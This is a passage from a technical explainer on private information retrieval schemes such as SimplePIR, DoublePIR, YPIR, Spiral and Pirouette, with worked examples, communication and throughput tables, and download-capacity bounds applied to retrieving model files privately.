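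Since A has 1,024 columns and b has one, 1,024/1,025 of the multiplication, or 99.9%, takes place before the query. The precomputed result serves every client and every later query, as long as each query uses a new secret. If a client used the same s twice, the server could subtract one query from the other. The A·s terms would cancel, leaving small errors everywhere except at the two wanted columns, which the server could identify by their values near Δ and −Δ.

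In *FrodoPIR*, Davidson, Pestana and Celi independently designed a scheme that Henzinger and colleagues describe as essentially the same. For a database of one million 1 KB records, *FrodoPIR* puts the server's cost at about $1 per 100,000 queries.

### The four records again

The records form a square, with 7 and 12 in the first row and 5 and 9 in the second. Let q be 1,000, so only the last three digits of any number matter. Let p be 20, which makes Δ = 50. The secret is a single number, so A has one column, with entries 341 and 586.

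The server computes the hint in advance:

- Row 1: 7 × 341 + 12 × 586 = 9,419, which becomes 419.
- Row 2: 5 × 341 + 9 × 586 = 6,979, which becomes 979.

The client wants the 12, in row 1 and column 2. It picks the secret 263 and the errors −1 and 1, and it adds Δ = 50 only at the second position:

- Column 1: 341 × 263 − 1 = 89,682, which becomes 682.
- Column 2: 586 × 263 + 1 + 50 = 154,169, which becomes 169.

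The server receives 682 and 169 and multiplies them by the database:

- Row 1: 7 × 682 + 12 × 169 = 6,802, which becomes 802.
- Row 2: 5 × 682 + 9 × 169 = 4,931, which becomes 931.

For row 1, the client multiplies the hint by its secret, 419 × 263 = 110,197, and keeps 197. It subtracts this from the server's answer: 802 − 197 = 605. The nearest multiple of 50 is 600, and 600/50 = 12. The same steps on row 2 give 454, which rounds to 450, and 450/50 = 9. The client can therefore read the whole second column.

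A server could break this example by trying all 1,000 possible secrets. In SimplePIR the secret is 1,024 numbers, each with about four billion possible values, which gives the usual 128 bits of security.

### Why the noise stays small enough

The result of 605 was 5 too high because the server multiplied the database by the client's errors along with the rest of the query: 7 × (−1) + 12 × 1 = 5. If every error is −1, 0 or 1, the noise in this row cannot exceed 7 + 12 = 19, which is below the limit of Δ/2 = 25. With errors as large as 2, the noise could reach 38, and the client might decode the wrong number.

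A real database has much longer rows. One with 2^30 entries has 32,768 per row, and for this size Henzinger and colleagues set p to 701, which makes the limit Δ/2 about 3.06 million. The server can store the entries as numbers between −350 and 350, since only their remainders modulo 701 matter. If every entry were 350 and every error 6.4, with no cancellation, the noise would reach about 73 million and decryption would fail.

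But each error is as likely to be negative as positive, so most of the noise cancels. The standard deviation of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. For this database it is at most √32,768 × 350 × 6.4, or about 405,000. Menon and Wu use a bound of the same form in their proof of correctness. The limit is about 7.5 standard deviations from zero. The probability of noise that large is below 2^−40 (about one in a trillion), the failure rate that Henzinger and colleagues allow.

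Longer rows produce more noise, so larger databases need a wider spacing Δ and therefore a smaller p. Henzinger and colleagues reduce p from 991 for a database of 2^26 entries to 247 for one of 2^42. Each entry holds about 10 bits in the smaller database and about 8 in the larger, so the larger one needs slightly more entries per gigabyte.

### What the square costs

For tiny records, the costs depend on the dimensions of the square matrix that holds the database. At roughly one byte per entry, a database of D bytes has about √D rows and √D columns.

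- *Upload*: one 4-byte number per column, or 4√D bytes.
- *Download*: one 4-byte number per row, again 4√D bytes.
- *Hint*: 1,024 numbers per row, or 4 KB × √D.
- *Server computation*: one multiplication and one addition per entry.

A 32 GB database has 2^35 one-byte entries, so each side of the square has 185,364 entries. The formulas give 724 KB of upload and 724 KB of download per query, plus a hint of 724 MB. A client that makes only one query has to download 725 MB to learn one byte. That takes about a minute at 100 megabits per second, compared with 46 minutes for the full 32 GB. A client that keeps the hint can make more than 20,000 queries before its total communication exceeds 32 GB.

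Because the client recovers a whole column, a record can fill several entries in the same column without adding communication or server computation. A later section covers the hint for records too long to fit in one column of a square matrix.

### Fetching the hint privately

In the four-record example, the client used 802 from the server's answer and 419 from the hint, and did not need 931 or 979. With a 32 GB database, a client downloads 185,364 rows of hint and uses only one of them for each query. Henzinger and colleagues' second scheme, DoublePIR, reduces this waste by applying the recursion of Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky. The client uses a second SimplePIR query to fetch the one row it needs.

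1. The server computes H in advance and DB·b when the query arrives, as before, but sends neither.
2. It attaches DB·b to H as an extra column. Each row of the combined table now holds the 1,025 numbers that a client needs to decode one row of the database.
3. It turns the table on its side, so that these rows become columns, because a SimplePIR query retrieves a column. It also splits each 32-bit number into about four digits small enough to serve as database entries.
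4. The client's second encrypted list selects the column it wants. After decoding that column, the client has its 1,025 numbers and finishes the first decryption as usual.

Menon and Wu describe the server's reply as an encryption of a ciphertext, and the client removes the two layers in turn.

This second SimplePIR also needs a hint, but a much smaller one. The table has about 4 × 1,025 rows whatever the database size, and each row needs 4 KB of hint, so the total is about 16 MB. The server can compute nearly all of it in advance, because only the attached column depends on the query. It sends the part that comes from that column with the reply, which is 32 KB. The client uploads two lists instead of one.

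A third level would need a hint of at least 4 GB, because each level multiplies the hint's size by about 1,024. DoublePIR also returns only one entry per query, about a byte, so it suits tiny records.

### Measurements on 32 GB

Menon and Wu timed both schemes on one core of a server processor, retrieving a single bit from a 32 GB database. They ran the original programs by Henzinger and colleagues and also their own versions, which use different parameters and round off the last bits of the numbers the server sends.

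| | Hint | Upload | Download | Server time | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePIR, original program | 724 MB | 724 KB | 724 KB | 3.08 s | 10.4 GB/s |
| SimplePIR, Menon and Wu's version | 448 MB | 1.0 MB | 448 KB | 2.56 s | 12.5 GB/s |
| DoublePIR, original program | 16 MB | 1.4 MB | 32 KB | 3.22 s | 9.9 GB/s |
| DoublePIR, Menon and Wu's version | 14 MB | 1.9 MB | 12 KB | 2.62 s | 12.2 GB/s |

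Both versions of SimplePIR exchange about 1.5 MB per query. The abstract of *YPIR* pairs the faster version's throughput of 12.5 GB/s with the slower version's 724 MB hint, but neither version achieved both figures.

The core could read memory at 14.6 GB/s, and the faster version of SimplePIR processed the database at 86% of that speed. DoublePIR was almost as fast because its second step works on a much smaller table.

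Preparing the hint takes far longer than answering a query. The original program needs more than two hours of processor time for 32 GB. Menon and Wu cut this to 11 minutes by giving A a regular structure that makes multiplication faster, but this relies on a more specialised version of the LWE assumption.

Henzinger and colleagues also compared SimplePIR with two-server schemes on their own machine. SimplePIR reached 10.3 GB/s per core, while a scheme based on distributed point functions reached 5.4 GB/s on each server. The basic XOR scheme reached 11.8 GB/s when each server read only the records in its set, but a server's running time then depends on the size of its set, which could give the other server a clue about the query. When both servers scanned everything to avoid this, throughput fell to 6.1 GB/s. A single-server scheme therefore no longer has to be slower than a two-server one,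 but the client has to download the hint.

### What changed since 2007

At 12.5 GB/s, the server spends about 0.01 nanoseconds on each bit of the database, compared with 3,700 nanoseconds in Sion and Carbunar's measurement. Sending a bit over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 10 nanoseconds, so the server can now answer a private query about a thousand times faster than it could send the whole database.

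Newer processors explain only part of the difference. Henzinger and colleagues ran the 1997 design on their own machine, with Paillier's encryption in place of the original, and measured a throughput of 0.131 MB per second. SimplePIR was almost 80,000 times faster. Because 0.131 MB per second is only about one megabit per second, Sion and Carbunar's conclusion still holds for the kind of scheme they studied.

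The rest of the difference comes from the arithmetic. A 1,024-bit number occupies 32 machine words. By the formula that Sion and Carbunar give for a standard method, multiplying two such numbers and reducing the result takes about 2,100 single-word operations, and the server does this for every bit. SimplePIR needs one word multiplication and one addition for every eight bits or so, and the reduction requires no extra operations. It therefore does around 17,000 times fewer multiplications for the same amount of data. Its numbers can be this short because the security of LWE comes from the length of the secret list, whereas the older encryption needs each number to be too long to factor.

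Olumofin and Goldberg had reached the same conclusion about the newer kind of encryption before SimplePIR. In *Revisiting the Computational Practicality of Private Information Retrieval*, they found that a scheme from the same mathematical family as LWE answered queries at least ten times faster than downloading the full database at realistic network speeds.

### When the database changes

Sion and Carbunar's comparison left out hints, which the schemes of their time did not need. A hint goes out of date when the database changes. Changing one entry alters one row of SimplePIR's hint, so a client can update its copy by downloading 4 KB. If the changes fall in many rows, the client has to download most of the hint again.

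Henzinger and colleagues faced this problem in the application they designed DoublePIR for. Browsers can check that a website's security certificate appears in a public log, but an ordinary lookup would reveal which site the user visited. The log contains about five billion entries, which fit in an 8 GB database of single bits, and it changes every day in scattered places. To limit downloads, Henzinger and colleagues had each client fetch a new 16 MB hint only once a week, so the client can't check a certificate issued since its last hint until it fetches the next one.

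Menon and Wu estimated that this would cost the operator $1,822 a week for a million clients, each making 20 lookups a week, if it sent hints weekly. More than 80% of that would pay for sending the hints. Sending them daily would raise the total to $10,863 a week, while computing the answers would still cost $253. Menon and Wu removed the hint by adding a different form of encryption, which the next section explains.

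## Ring-based encryption: shorter queries and no hint to download

An LWE ciphertext contains about a thousand random numbers but encrypts only one value. Ring learning with errors, or ring LWE, is a variant that encrypts thousands of values in one ciphertext. Some schemes encrypt the whole query with ring LWE, which shortens it to tens of kilobytes but slows the server. Others keep SimplePIR's fast scan and use ring LWE only afterwards, so the client no longer has to download the hint.

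### Thousands of values in one ciphertext

Ring LWE replaces lists of numbers with polynomials. The four example records become the coefficients of 7 + 12X + 5X² + 9X³. Every polynomial has d coefficients, where d is a power of two such as 2,048 or 4,096, and the rule X^d = −1 keeps products at that length. With d = 4, multiplying the example by X gives 7X + 12X² + 5X³ + 9X⁴, which equals −9 + 7X + 12X² + 5X³ because X⁴ = −1. Each coefficient moves up one place, and the last moves to the front with its sign reversed.

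Encryption has the same form as before,

b = a·s + e + Δ·m (mod q),

but the random part a, the secret s, the error e and the message m are now single polynomials. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b), so d values take 2d numbers. Plain LWE needs d + 1 numbers for each value, or d(d + 1) in all. For d = 2,048, ring LWE is about 1,000 times more compact.

Ring LWE is a stronger assumption than LWE because the extra structure could in principle help an attacker. Kang and Schild note in *Pirouette* that no known attack exploits this structure. Designers therefore choose parameters as they would for plain LWE.

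### Expanding a short query

*IVE* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a design for a PIR processor, describes three steps that most ring-based schemes share. The server first turns one ciphertext into a full list of encrypted 0s and 1s.

To select position i, counting from 0, the client encrypts the polynomial X^i. With four positions, this is c₀ + c₁X + c₂X² + c₃X³, where cᵢ is 1 and the other coefficients are 0. The server separates the coefficients without decrypting them.

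1. It replaces X with X⁵. Since X⁴ = −1, X⁵ equals −X, so the signs of c₁ and c₃ change.
2. It adds the result to the original, which leaves 2(c₀ + c₂X²). It also subtracts the result from the original and divides by X, which leaves 2(c₁ + c₃X²).
3. In each half it replaces X with X³, which turns X² into −X². Adding and subtracting again separates c₀ from c₂ and c₁ from c₃.

The four ciphertexts now hold 4c₀, 4c₁, 4c₂ and 4c₃. The client cancels the factor of 4 by scaling its query in advance. To request the second record, it encrypts X scaled this way, and the server ends up with encryptions of 0, 1, 0 and 0.

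Each round doubles the number of ciphertexts, so 256 selectors take eight rounds. Each round also needs a key from the client, because replacing X in a ciphertext replaces it in the secret too. The key is the altered secret encrypted under the original one, and the server uses it to convert the ciphertext back. With the parameters of Kim and colleagues, each key is 560 KB.

### Selecting, then halving

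The latent catalogue illustrates the other two steps. Suppose the server divides its 131,072 latents into 512 groups of 256. It multiplies the latents in each group by the 256 selectors and adds the products, as in the simplest homomorphic scheme. This leaves 512 encrypted candidates, one from each group.

The server then pairs off the candidates and uses an encrypted bit β to choose between the two in each pair, y₀ and y₁:

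chosen = y₀ + β × (y₁ − y₀).

The result is y₀ if β is 0 and y₁ if β is 1. Each round uses the same bit for every pair, so nine bits reduce 512 candidates to one. The client can pack these bits into the same ciphertext as the first selection.

The first selection multiplies encrypted selectors by unencrypted records, but here both β and the candidates are encrypted. Multiplying two ring ciphertexts in the ordinary way also multiplies their noise. OnionPIR, from 2021, avoids this by encrypting β in a larger form called RGSW, so that each multiplication only adds noise. In the design of Kim and colleagues, an RGSW ciphertext is 1,120 KB, compared with 112 KB for an ordinary one. The server makes the RGSW ciphertexts while expanding the query, so the client doesn't have to send them.

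SealPIR (2018) expands queries but uses Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky's recursion instead of a halving step. Spiral (2022) combines expansion and halving so that a query is only about 14 KB.

### Why the first selection takes the most work

The first selection is the only step that processes every record, and Kim and colleagues calculate that it accounts for 58–66% of all multiplications on databases of 2 to 16 GB. Each of their polynomials holds 16 KB, so a latent fills two, and the first selection processes 262,144 polynomials. The halving rounds need only 1,022 products, but each takes far more computation because the server must first split a ciphertext into small digits. A larger first dimension reduces halving but increases expansion, and total computation is lowest with 256 to 512 selectors.

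Ring-based schemes also make the database larger in memory. To multiply polynomials quickly, the server stores them in number-theoretic transform (NTT) form, where a product takes one multiplication per coefficient. Each stored number then needs as many bits as a number in a ciphertext, so in Spiral, 8 bits of data become about 64. Menon and Wu point out that a core reading memory at 14.6 GB/s can therefore process at most 1.8 GB of Spiral's database per second. When they tried SimplePIR with ring ciphertexts, its throughput fell from 11.5 to 3.2 GB/s.

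The expansion keys are also too large to send with every query, so the server stores a set for each client. For a 1 GB database, Spiral's keys take over 12 MB per client, or about 12 TB for a million clients. Newer designs reduce this overhead. *YsPIR* (Lv, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a scheme that needs about a third as much advance communication as KsPIR, a 2024 scheme, and has 1.64 times its throughput.

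Even with smaller keys, the server must know which client is asking in order to find the right keys, as Li, Micciancio and colleagues point out in *Hintless Single-Server Private Information Retrieval*. A client that hides its network address behind a relay, as Apple's phones do, would still reveal that its queries come from the same client. It could replace its keys often, but would have to upload the new ones each time.

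### Letting the server compute the correction

Li and colleagues designed HintlessPIR so that the client stores no hint and the server stores no keys. They started from SimplePIR, in which the client receives DB·b and subtracts H·s, where H is the hint and s is the client's secret. The client needs only the product H·s, not H itself, so in HintlessPIR it sends an encryption of s. The server multiplies this by H and returns an encryption of H·s.

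A ring ciphertext can hold a list in a form that allows entry-by-entry multiplication, and the server can rotate the list with a key from the client. For a hint with rows (h₁, h₂) and (h₃, h₄), the server computes

(h₁, h₄) × (s₁, s₂) + (h₂, h₃) × (s₂, s₁).

The first entry is h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ and the second is h₄s₂ + h₃s₁, as required. A larger hint needs more rotations, but the same key works for all of them.

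The server can do most of the slow arithmetic before any query arrives. Like the matrix A in SimplePIR, the random part a of each ciphertext comes from a public seed, so the server can compute in advance how its operations will transform that part. In Li and colleagues' test on an 8.59 GB database of 32 KB records, preparing SimplePIR's hint took 2,116 seconds, and HintlessPIR's extra preparation took another 12 seconds.

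On the same database, a laptop core answered a HintlessPIR query in 2.3 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for SimplePIR and 12.9 seconds for Spiral. The paper lists 518 KB of upload and 1.6 MB of download, but the upload looks too small because the same table lists the same upload for a 1.07 GB database. Menon and Wu ran the program on an 8 GB database, retrieving a single bit, and measured an upload of 1.4 MB.

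The download is large because the entries of H are 32-bit numbers and the products are even larger. The ring encryption has to treat all their digits as part of the message, although the client will discard most of them as noise or padding.

### Packing many ciphertexts into a few

YPIR, by Menon and Wu, avoids this expansion by repackaging the server's encrypted answers. It uses a 2021 method by Chen, Dai, Kim and Song that packs d LWE ciphertexts into one ring ciphertext.

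The server can rearrange an LWE ciphertext into a ring ciphertext that encrypts a polynomial whose constant term is the wanted value and whose other coefficients are junk. For example, if d = 2, then X² = −1, and the server might hold encryptions of 12 + 3X and 9 + 5X. The client needs only the constant terms, 12 and 9.

1. Multiply the second polynomial by X: 9X + 5X² = −5 + 9X.
2. Add this to the first polynomial to get 7 + 12X, and subtract it from the first to get 17 − 6X.
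3. Replace X with −X in the difference: 17 + 6X.
4. Add this to the sum from step 2: 24 + 18X, or 2 × (12 + 9X).

The junk has cancelled, and one polynomial now holds both values, which is query expansion in reverse. With d = 2,048, the full process takes eleven rounds, each with its own key. YPIR's query includes these keys, which total 462 KB, so the server doesn't need to store anything between queries. The keys are encryptions of altered versions of the secret under the secret itself, so YPIR's security also depends on the assumption that this is safe. Most ring-based PIR schemes make the same assumption.

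For an 8 GB database, packing shrinks DoublePIR's complete reply, including its 16 MB hint, to 12 KB. The server can again process the random parts beforehand. On a 4 GB database, this reduced packing's share of the answering time from 51% to 10%.

Packing takes about 39 milliseconds regardless of database size, so it takes up a smaller share of the processing time on larger databases. YPIR reached 7.8 GB/s when retrieving one bit from a 1 GB database, and HintlessPIR reached 1.3 GB/s. On a 32 GB database, YPIR reached 12.1 GB/s with 2.5 MB of communication, and HintlessPIR reached 6.4 GB/s with 5.6 MB. After about 15 queries to the 32 GB database, a client that keeps DoublePIR's hint has exchanged less data in total than it would have with YPIR, provided the database hasn't changed.

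For the certificate log, Menon and Wu estimate that serving a million clients would cost the operator $228 a week with YPIR and $3,708 with HintlessPIR. YPIR would cost an eighth as much as DoublePIR with weekly hints. These estimates use Amazon's prices. Amazon charges for outgoing data but not incoming data, so the operator pays nothing to receive YPIR's large queries.

The client still has to upload the packing keys. In *InsPIRe*, Mahdavi, Patel and colleagues (2025) reduce this upload with a packing method that needs two keys instead of one for each round. They report keys a fifth the size of YPIR's, up to 50% less query communication and up to 25% higher throughput. InsPIRe also shortens the rest of the query. The client sends only one more ciphertext for the second level of selection, and the server uses it to evaluate a polynomial at an encrypted point.

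### Preparing the correction before the client asks

*ZipPIR* (Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum, 2026) computes H·s with Paillier encryption, an older scheme based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. One 768-byte Paillier ciphertext holds dozens of the values the client needs, but computing on it is slow. *ZipPIR* splits the secret in two so that the slow part can be done before the query.

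The client and server derive a random ciphertext from a shared seed. Only the client can decrypt it, which yields a random number r. Before any query, the server multiplies this ciphertext by the hint to get an encryption of H·r. When the client wants a record, it sends s − r, which reveals nothing about s because r is random. The server computes H·(s − r) with ordinary arithmetic and adds the result to the encryption of H·r, which gives an encryption of H·s.

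In the earlier four-record example, the hint entry was 419 and the secret was 263. If r is 100, the server prepares an encryption of 419 × 100 = 41,900. The client later sends 263 − 100 = 163, and the server computes 419 × 163 = 68,297. The two products add up to 110,197, which equals 419 × 263.

A client can use each r only once, so the server must prepare separately for every query a client might make. For a 1 GB database, this takes 120 KB of storage per query. Preparing one query for each of a million clients would take about 120 GB, and the server would have to update all of that stored data whenever the database changed. By the formulas in *ZipPIR*, each preparation takes about 224,000 Paillier multiplications, which the reported throughput excludes. The server also has to recognise the client, as it does with Spiral. Anyone who factors the client's 3,072-bit number can find r and then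 s, so ZipPIR again exposes stored queries to future advances in factoring.

### Measurements on large records

Mahdavi and colleagues ran ZipPIR and six other schemes on the same machine, using one core for each query. The table shows their results for six of the seven on a 1 GB database with records of at least 16 KB. YPIR here is the variant for large records, which Menon and Wu built on SimplePIR instead of DoublePIR.

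| Scheme | Server storage per client | Query | Response | Server time | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealPIR | 1,350 KB | 90 KB | 181 KB | 9.07 s | 0.11 GB/s |
| OnionPIR | 5,538 KB | 256 KB | 128 KB | 9.66 s | 0.11 GB/s |
| Spiral | 12,656 KB | 14 KB | 20 KB | 3.08 s | 0.33 GB/s |
| HintlessPIR | none | 488 KB | 1,748 KB | 0.97 s | 1.1 GB/s |
| YPIR | none | 686 KB | 120 KB | 0.52 s | 2.0 GB/s |
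| ZipPIR | 120 KB per query | 708 KB | 181 KB | 0.34 s | 3.0 GB/s |

YPIR exchanges 806 KB in total and HintlessPIR 2,236 KB, but their transfer times on a phone are similar because YPIR's query is larger and uploads are slower than downloads. Li and colleagues used the median speeds of US mobile connections in August 2023, which were 8.3 megabits per second for uploads and 85 for downloads. At those speeds, both transfers take between 0.6 and 0.7 seconds. Spiral's takes less than 0.02 seconds once the server has the client's keys.

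ZipPIR's advantage over YPIR shrinks as the database grows, from 2.3 times the throughput at 256 MB to 1.2 times at 2 GB. If both running times kept rising at the rate seen between 1 and 2 GB, the two schemes would be equally fast at about 4 GB, the size of the latent catalogue, with each taking around 1.1 seconds to answer. At that size, ZipPIR would still need extra storage and preparation but would be no faster than YPIR.

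A YPIR query contains the 462 KB of packing keys and 7 bytes for each column of the database, so with one latent per column, the upload is 1,358 KB. The response remains 120 KB, so the expansion factor is 3.75. The client could fetch about 2,800 latents before using more communication than downloading the whole catalogue.

Based on Li and colleagues' measurements on 32 KB records, Spiral would exchange only about 80 KB per latent, so the communication it saves would offset the size of its keys after about ten latents. But each answer would take one core six to nine seconds to compute, several times as long as with YPIR.

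### A 36-byte query

Respire, from 2024, adapts the expand, select and halve design to small records. To fetch one record from an 8 GB database of 33 million 256-byte records, the client sends 14.8 KB and receives 2 KB. Pirouette, by Kang and Schild, reduces that query to 36 bytes.

A Pirouette query is a single LWE ciphertext that encrypts the record's position as an ordinary number. The client sends one 4-byte number and a 32-byte seed, from which the server generates the random part of the ciphertext. The server then has to recover the structure that other schemes put into the query. It splits the encrypted position into 25 encrypted bits, converts each bit to RGSW form and builds the list of selectors from them. It then continues much as Respire does.

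*Pirouette* compares four options on this database. One is transciphering, the usual way to shorten homomorphic queries. The client encrypts its query with a compact conventional cipher, and the server removes that layer under homomorphic encryption. PirouetteH is a variant of Pirouette in which the client encrypts each bit of the position separately. All times are for one core.

| Scheme | Keys uploaded in advance | Query | Server time |
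|---|---|---|---|
| Respire | 4 MB | 14.8 KB | 30 s |
| Respire with transciphering | 91 MB | 336 bytes | 486 s |
| PirouetteH | 650 MB | 60 bytes | 55 s |
| Pirouette | 1.2 GB | 36 bytes | 60 s |

The slowdown is larger on small databases, because unpacking the position takes a long time even when there is little to search. On 256 MB, Pirouette took 19 seconds and Respire took 1.5. Running on 32 cores shortened Pirouette's time on 8 GB from 60 seconds to 14. In both schemes, the 8 GB database takes up about 128 GB of memory once the server has transformed it.

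For almost any client, Pirouette's keys add more upload than its smaller queries save. A client would have to make more than 80,000 queries before Pirouette's total upload fell below Respire's. Kang and Schild call it impractical to offset the keys this way. They suggest Pirouette for devices that can load the keys over a fast connection and later have very little upload capacity, and they mention links between satellites and the ground as a case where query size matters.

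This trade helps little with model data. Even for 256-byte records, the 2 KB response is more than 50 times the size of Pirouette's query. For a latent, the response is at least 32 KB, so shrinking Spiral's 14 KB query to 36 bytes would cut traffic by less than a third.

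## Large files: bytes received for each byte wanted

The length of a query depends on the number of records on the server, not on their length. Sabhnani and Wu's system exchanges 688 KB per query on a database shaped like the latent catalogue, and 768 KB to retrieve a Wikipedia article of up to 128 KB from an 8 GB database. Kim's AltoPIR uses the same message format, with 64 KB of keys, 4 bytes of query for each record in the database, and 3.5 bytes of reply for each byte of the wanted record. These sizes account for both totals, with the reply making up 112 KB of the first and 448 KB of the second. For a 100 MB adapter, the same format would require about 100 KB of upload and a 350 MB reply.

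When records are long, only the reply and the server's scan of the database still matter. An expansion factor of 3.5 lengthens a 21-minute checkpoint download to 75 minutes, however fast the server is.

### The least that several servers can send

In the two-server XOR scheme, each server returns an answer as long as one record, so the expansion factor is 2. With more servers, the client can reduce this factor by dividing each record into pieces. With three servers, for example, it divides each record into halves and sends server A a random set of half-records. It sends server B the same set, except that it adds the first half of the wanted record if it was absent or removes it if it was present. It sends server C server A's set with the same change made for the second half. XORing A's answer with B's gives the first half, and XORing A's with C's gives the second. Each answer is half a record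 long, so the client receives 1.5 times the record's length. With s servers and s − 1 pieces per record, the expansion factor is s/(s − 1). *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (Ulukus, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2021) credits this scheme to Shah and colleagues.

Sun and Jafar (2016), in *The Capacity of Private Information Retrieval*, proved how far the download can fall when no servers collude and privacy has to hold against unlimited computing power. The highest possible download rate, meaning bytes wanted divided by bytes received, is

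(1 + 1/s + 1/s² + … + 1/s^(N−1))^(−1).

They call this maximum the capacity. The smallest possible expansion factor is its inverse, the sum in brackets. Each term is 1/s times the one before, so the sum equals (1 − 1/s^N)/(1 − 1/s), which approaches s/(s − 1) as the number of records grows. Two servers must send at least 1.5 times the record if the catalogue has two records, 1.75 times if it has three, and 1.998 times if it has ten. For the adapters and checkpoints, the minimum with two servers is effectively 2. Three servers lower it to 1.5 and ten servers to 1.11. With one server every term is 1, so the sum is N and the client must download the whole database, as Chor and colleagues had already proved.

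The theorem excludes uploads and assumes that records can be arbitrarily long, but the assumption about length matters little. *Optimal Download Cost of Private Information Retrieval for Arbitrary Message Length* (Sun and Jafar, 2016) showed that the minimum download for a record of L symbols is L times the same factor, rounded up to a whole symbol.

### Two servers and two files

When the catalogue has only two files, U and V, the client can receive noticeably fewer bytes. Each file is split into halves. The client tosses a coin and sends the requests in the table.

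| Coin | Wanted file | Server A sends | Server B sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | U | U₁ and V₂ | U₂ ⊕ V₂ |
| Heads | V | U₁ and V₂ | U₁ ⊕ V₁ |
| Tails | U | U₂ and V₁ | U₁ ⊕ V₁ |
| Tails | V | U₂ and V₁ | U₂ ⊕ V₂ |

Let U be 7, or 0111, and let V be 12, or 1100. If the client wants V and the coin lands heads, server A sends U₁ = 01 and V₂ = 00, and server B sends 01 ⊕ 11 = 10. The client gets the second half of V directly from A and XORs B's answer with U₁ to get the first half, 10 ⊕ 01 = 11. Whichever file the client wants, each server receives each of its two possible requests with probability 1/2.

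The client downloads three half-files to get the two it wants, an expansion factor of 1.5. This is half a file less than in the plain XOR scheme, because server A's answer includes half of the wanted file along with an unwanted half, which the client uses to unmask the rest of the wanted file.

No scheme can do better, because the answers must also contain information about the file the client doesn't want. If the client wanted V, the two answers together would have to contain all of V, so at least one server's answer would contain at least half of it. For privacy, the query to that server must have the same distribution when the client wants U, so the server's answer then contains just as much about V. The client therefore receives at least 1.5 files' worth of data, one about U and half about V. If there is a third file W, the same reasoning shows that a client that wants V receives at least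 1.5 files' worth of data about V and W. One server's answer therefore contains at least 0.75 files' worth of that data, and the minimum for a client that wants U rises to 1.75.

For two servers, the original XOR scheme also becomes optimal if a server that receives an empty set sends nothing, since it has no records to add up. Each server receives an empty set with probability 1/2^N, so the average download is 2 × (1 − 1/2^N) records, which equals the minimum in the theorem. With 10,000 adapters, however, an empty set will never occur in practice.

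*Information-Theoretic Privacy in Federated Submodel learning* (Kim and Lee, 2020) applies the capacity result to model weights. A device downloads one of several submodels, trains it on its own data and uploads the changes, and no server may learn which submodel the device chose. The device downloads the theorem's minimum plus auxiliary data about as long as one submodel. The upload is much larger because the device sends every server an update for every submodel. With ten submodels of 100 MB and two servers, the device would download about 300 MB and upload 2.1 GB.

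### Why ciphertexts are longer than their contents

The capacity theorem doesn't apply to schemes with computational privacy, so a single server can achieve an expansion factor below 2. But encryption lengthens the server's response. Each ring LWE ciphertext includes a random polynomial that doubles its length, and the modulus q leaves room for noise, which makes each number longer than the one it encrypts.

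Menon and Wu, in *Spiral*, reduce both overheads. They encrypt an n × n grid of polynomials at once, which needs only n random polynomials for n² that carry data. When the server has finished computing, no more noise will build up, so it rounds the ciphertext to smaller moduli, q₁ for the data part and q₂ for the random part. If the encrypted numbers are below p, the expansion factor is

(n² × log q₁ + n × log q₂)/(n² × log p).

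For a database of 16,384 records of 100 KB, Menon and Wu set n to 2, with 9 bits for p, 11 for q₁ and 21 for q₂. The factor is then (44 + 42)/36, or about 2.4.

When a file is long, a longer query adds relatively little to the total communication. In the variant SpiralStream, the client uploads the selectors in full, so the server doesn't have to expand them. Expansion adds noise, and without it the server can fit more data into each number. In SpiralPack, the server computes with n = 1, which is faster, and then packs the results into one ciphertext with a larger n. SpiralStreamPack combines both changes. The table gives results for 4,096 records of whatever length suits each variant best. The throughput figures exclude query expansion.

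| Variant | Keys, uploaded once | Query | Expansion factor | Throughput on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 31 MB | 14 KB | 2.30 | 0.54 GB/s |
| SpiralPack | 156 MB | 14 KB | 1.40 | 0.64 GB/s |
| SpiralStream | 3 MB | 15 MB | 2.03 | 1.20 GB/s |
| SpiralStreamPack | 125 MB | 15 MB | 1.24 | 1.57 GB/s |

With SpiralStreamPack, one server sends less data than two servers must send in total to provide perfect privacy. A client would download about 20 GB to retrieve a 16 GB checkpoint, and the keys and query would add less than 1%. For a client that wants a single 100 MB adapter, the keys cancel SpiralStreamPack's advantage over plain Spiral. SpiralStreamPack would transfer about 264 MB in total, and plain Spiral about 261 MB.

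SimplePIR's answers are longer. Each database entry holds about 10 bits, and the server returns a 32-bit number for it, so the expansion factor is about 3.3 at best. It was 6.6 in Kim's test, where the client received 211 KB for a 32 KB record. The query had 16,384 numbers for 32,768 records, so each column held two records and the client received both. The hintless schemes Kim tested sent 94 to 152 KB for the same record, a factor of 2.9 to 4.8.

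Shorter replies require more computation. At about 10 GB/s per core, SimplePIR would scan the 1 TB adapter catalogue in 100 seconds of processor time, while SpiralStreamPack would take about 640 seconds. SpiralStreamPack's reply would be about 200 MB shorter, which cuts the download by 16 seconds at 100 megabits per second. If the work divides perfectly among cores, SpiralStreamPack delivers the adapter sooner only when the server uses more than about 33 cores for the query.

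### One query for every chunk

One Spiral ciphertext holds far less than a whole file. With the settings for 100 KB records, it holds 8,192 numbers of 9 bits, or 9,216 bytes, so the server splits each record into 11 chunks. It treats its data as 11 databases, the first containing the first chunk of every record, the second containing the second chunk, and so on. It expands the 14 KB query once and applies the same selectors to all 11 databases. It then returns 11 ciphertexts of 22 KB each, 242 KB in total. The last chunk is partly empty, which raises the expansion factor from 2.39 to 2.42.

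Unlike using one secret for two SimplePIR queries, using one query for all of a record's chunks is safe, because the server has only one ciphertext and learns nothing new by multiplying it by more data. The server knows that all the chunks belong to one record, but this is true of every request. All records must have the same number of chunks, so shorter files need padding.

The XOR scheme can likewise reuse one random set for all chunks. Chunks also let many machines work on one query. A hundred machines could each store a different 1 MB slice of every adapter, for a total of 10 GB per machine, and each would send its part of the answer.

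### Hints that outgrow the catalogue

Cutting files into chunks doesn't shrink SimplePIR's hint, because every chunk needs its own hint. The hint takes 4,096 bytes for each row of the database matrix. With one record per column and about one byte per entry, a database of N records of R bytes each has about R rows, so the hint is about 4,096 × R bytes long. The database is N × R bytes long, so the hint is larger than the database whenever the catalogue has fewer than about 4,096 records.

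Kim's measurements roughly agree. The hint was 211 MB for columns of 64 KB, or about 3,400 bytes for each byte in a column. The ratio is below 4,096 because each entry holds nearly 10 bits instead of 8.

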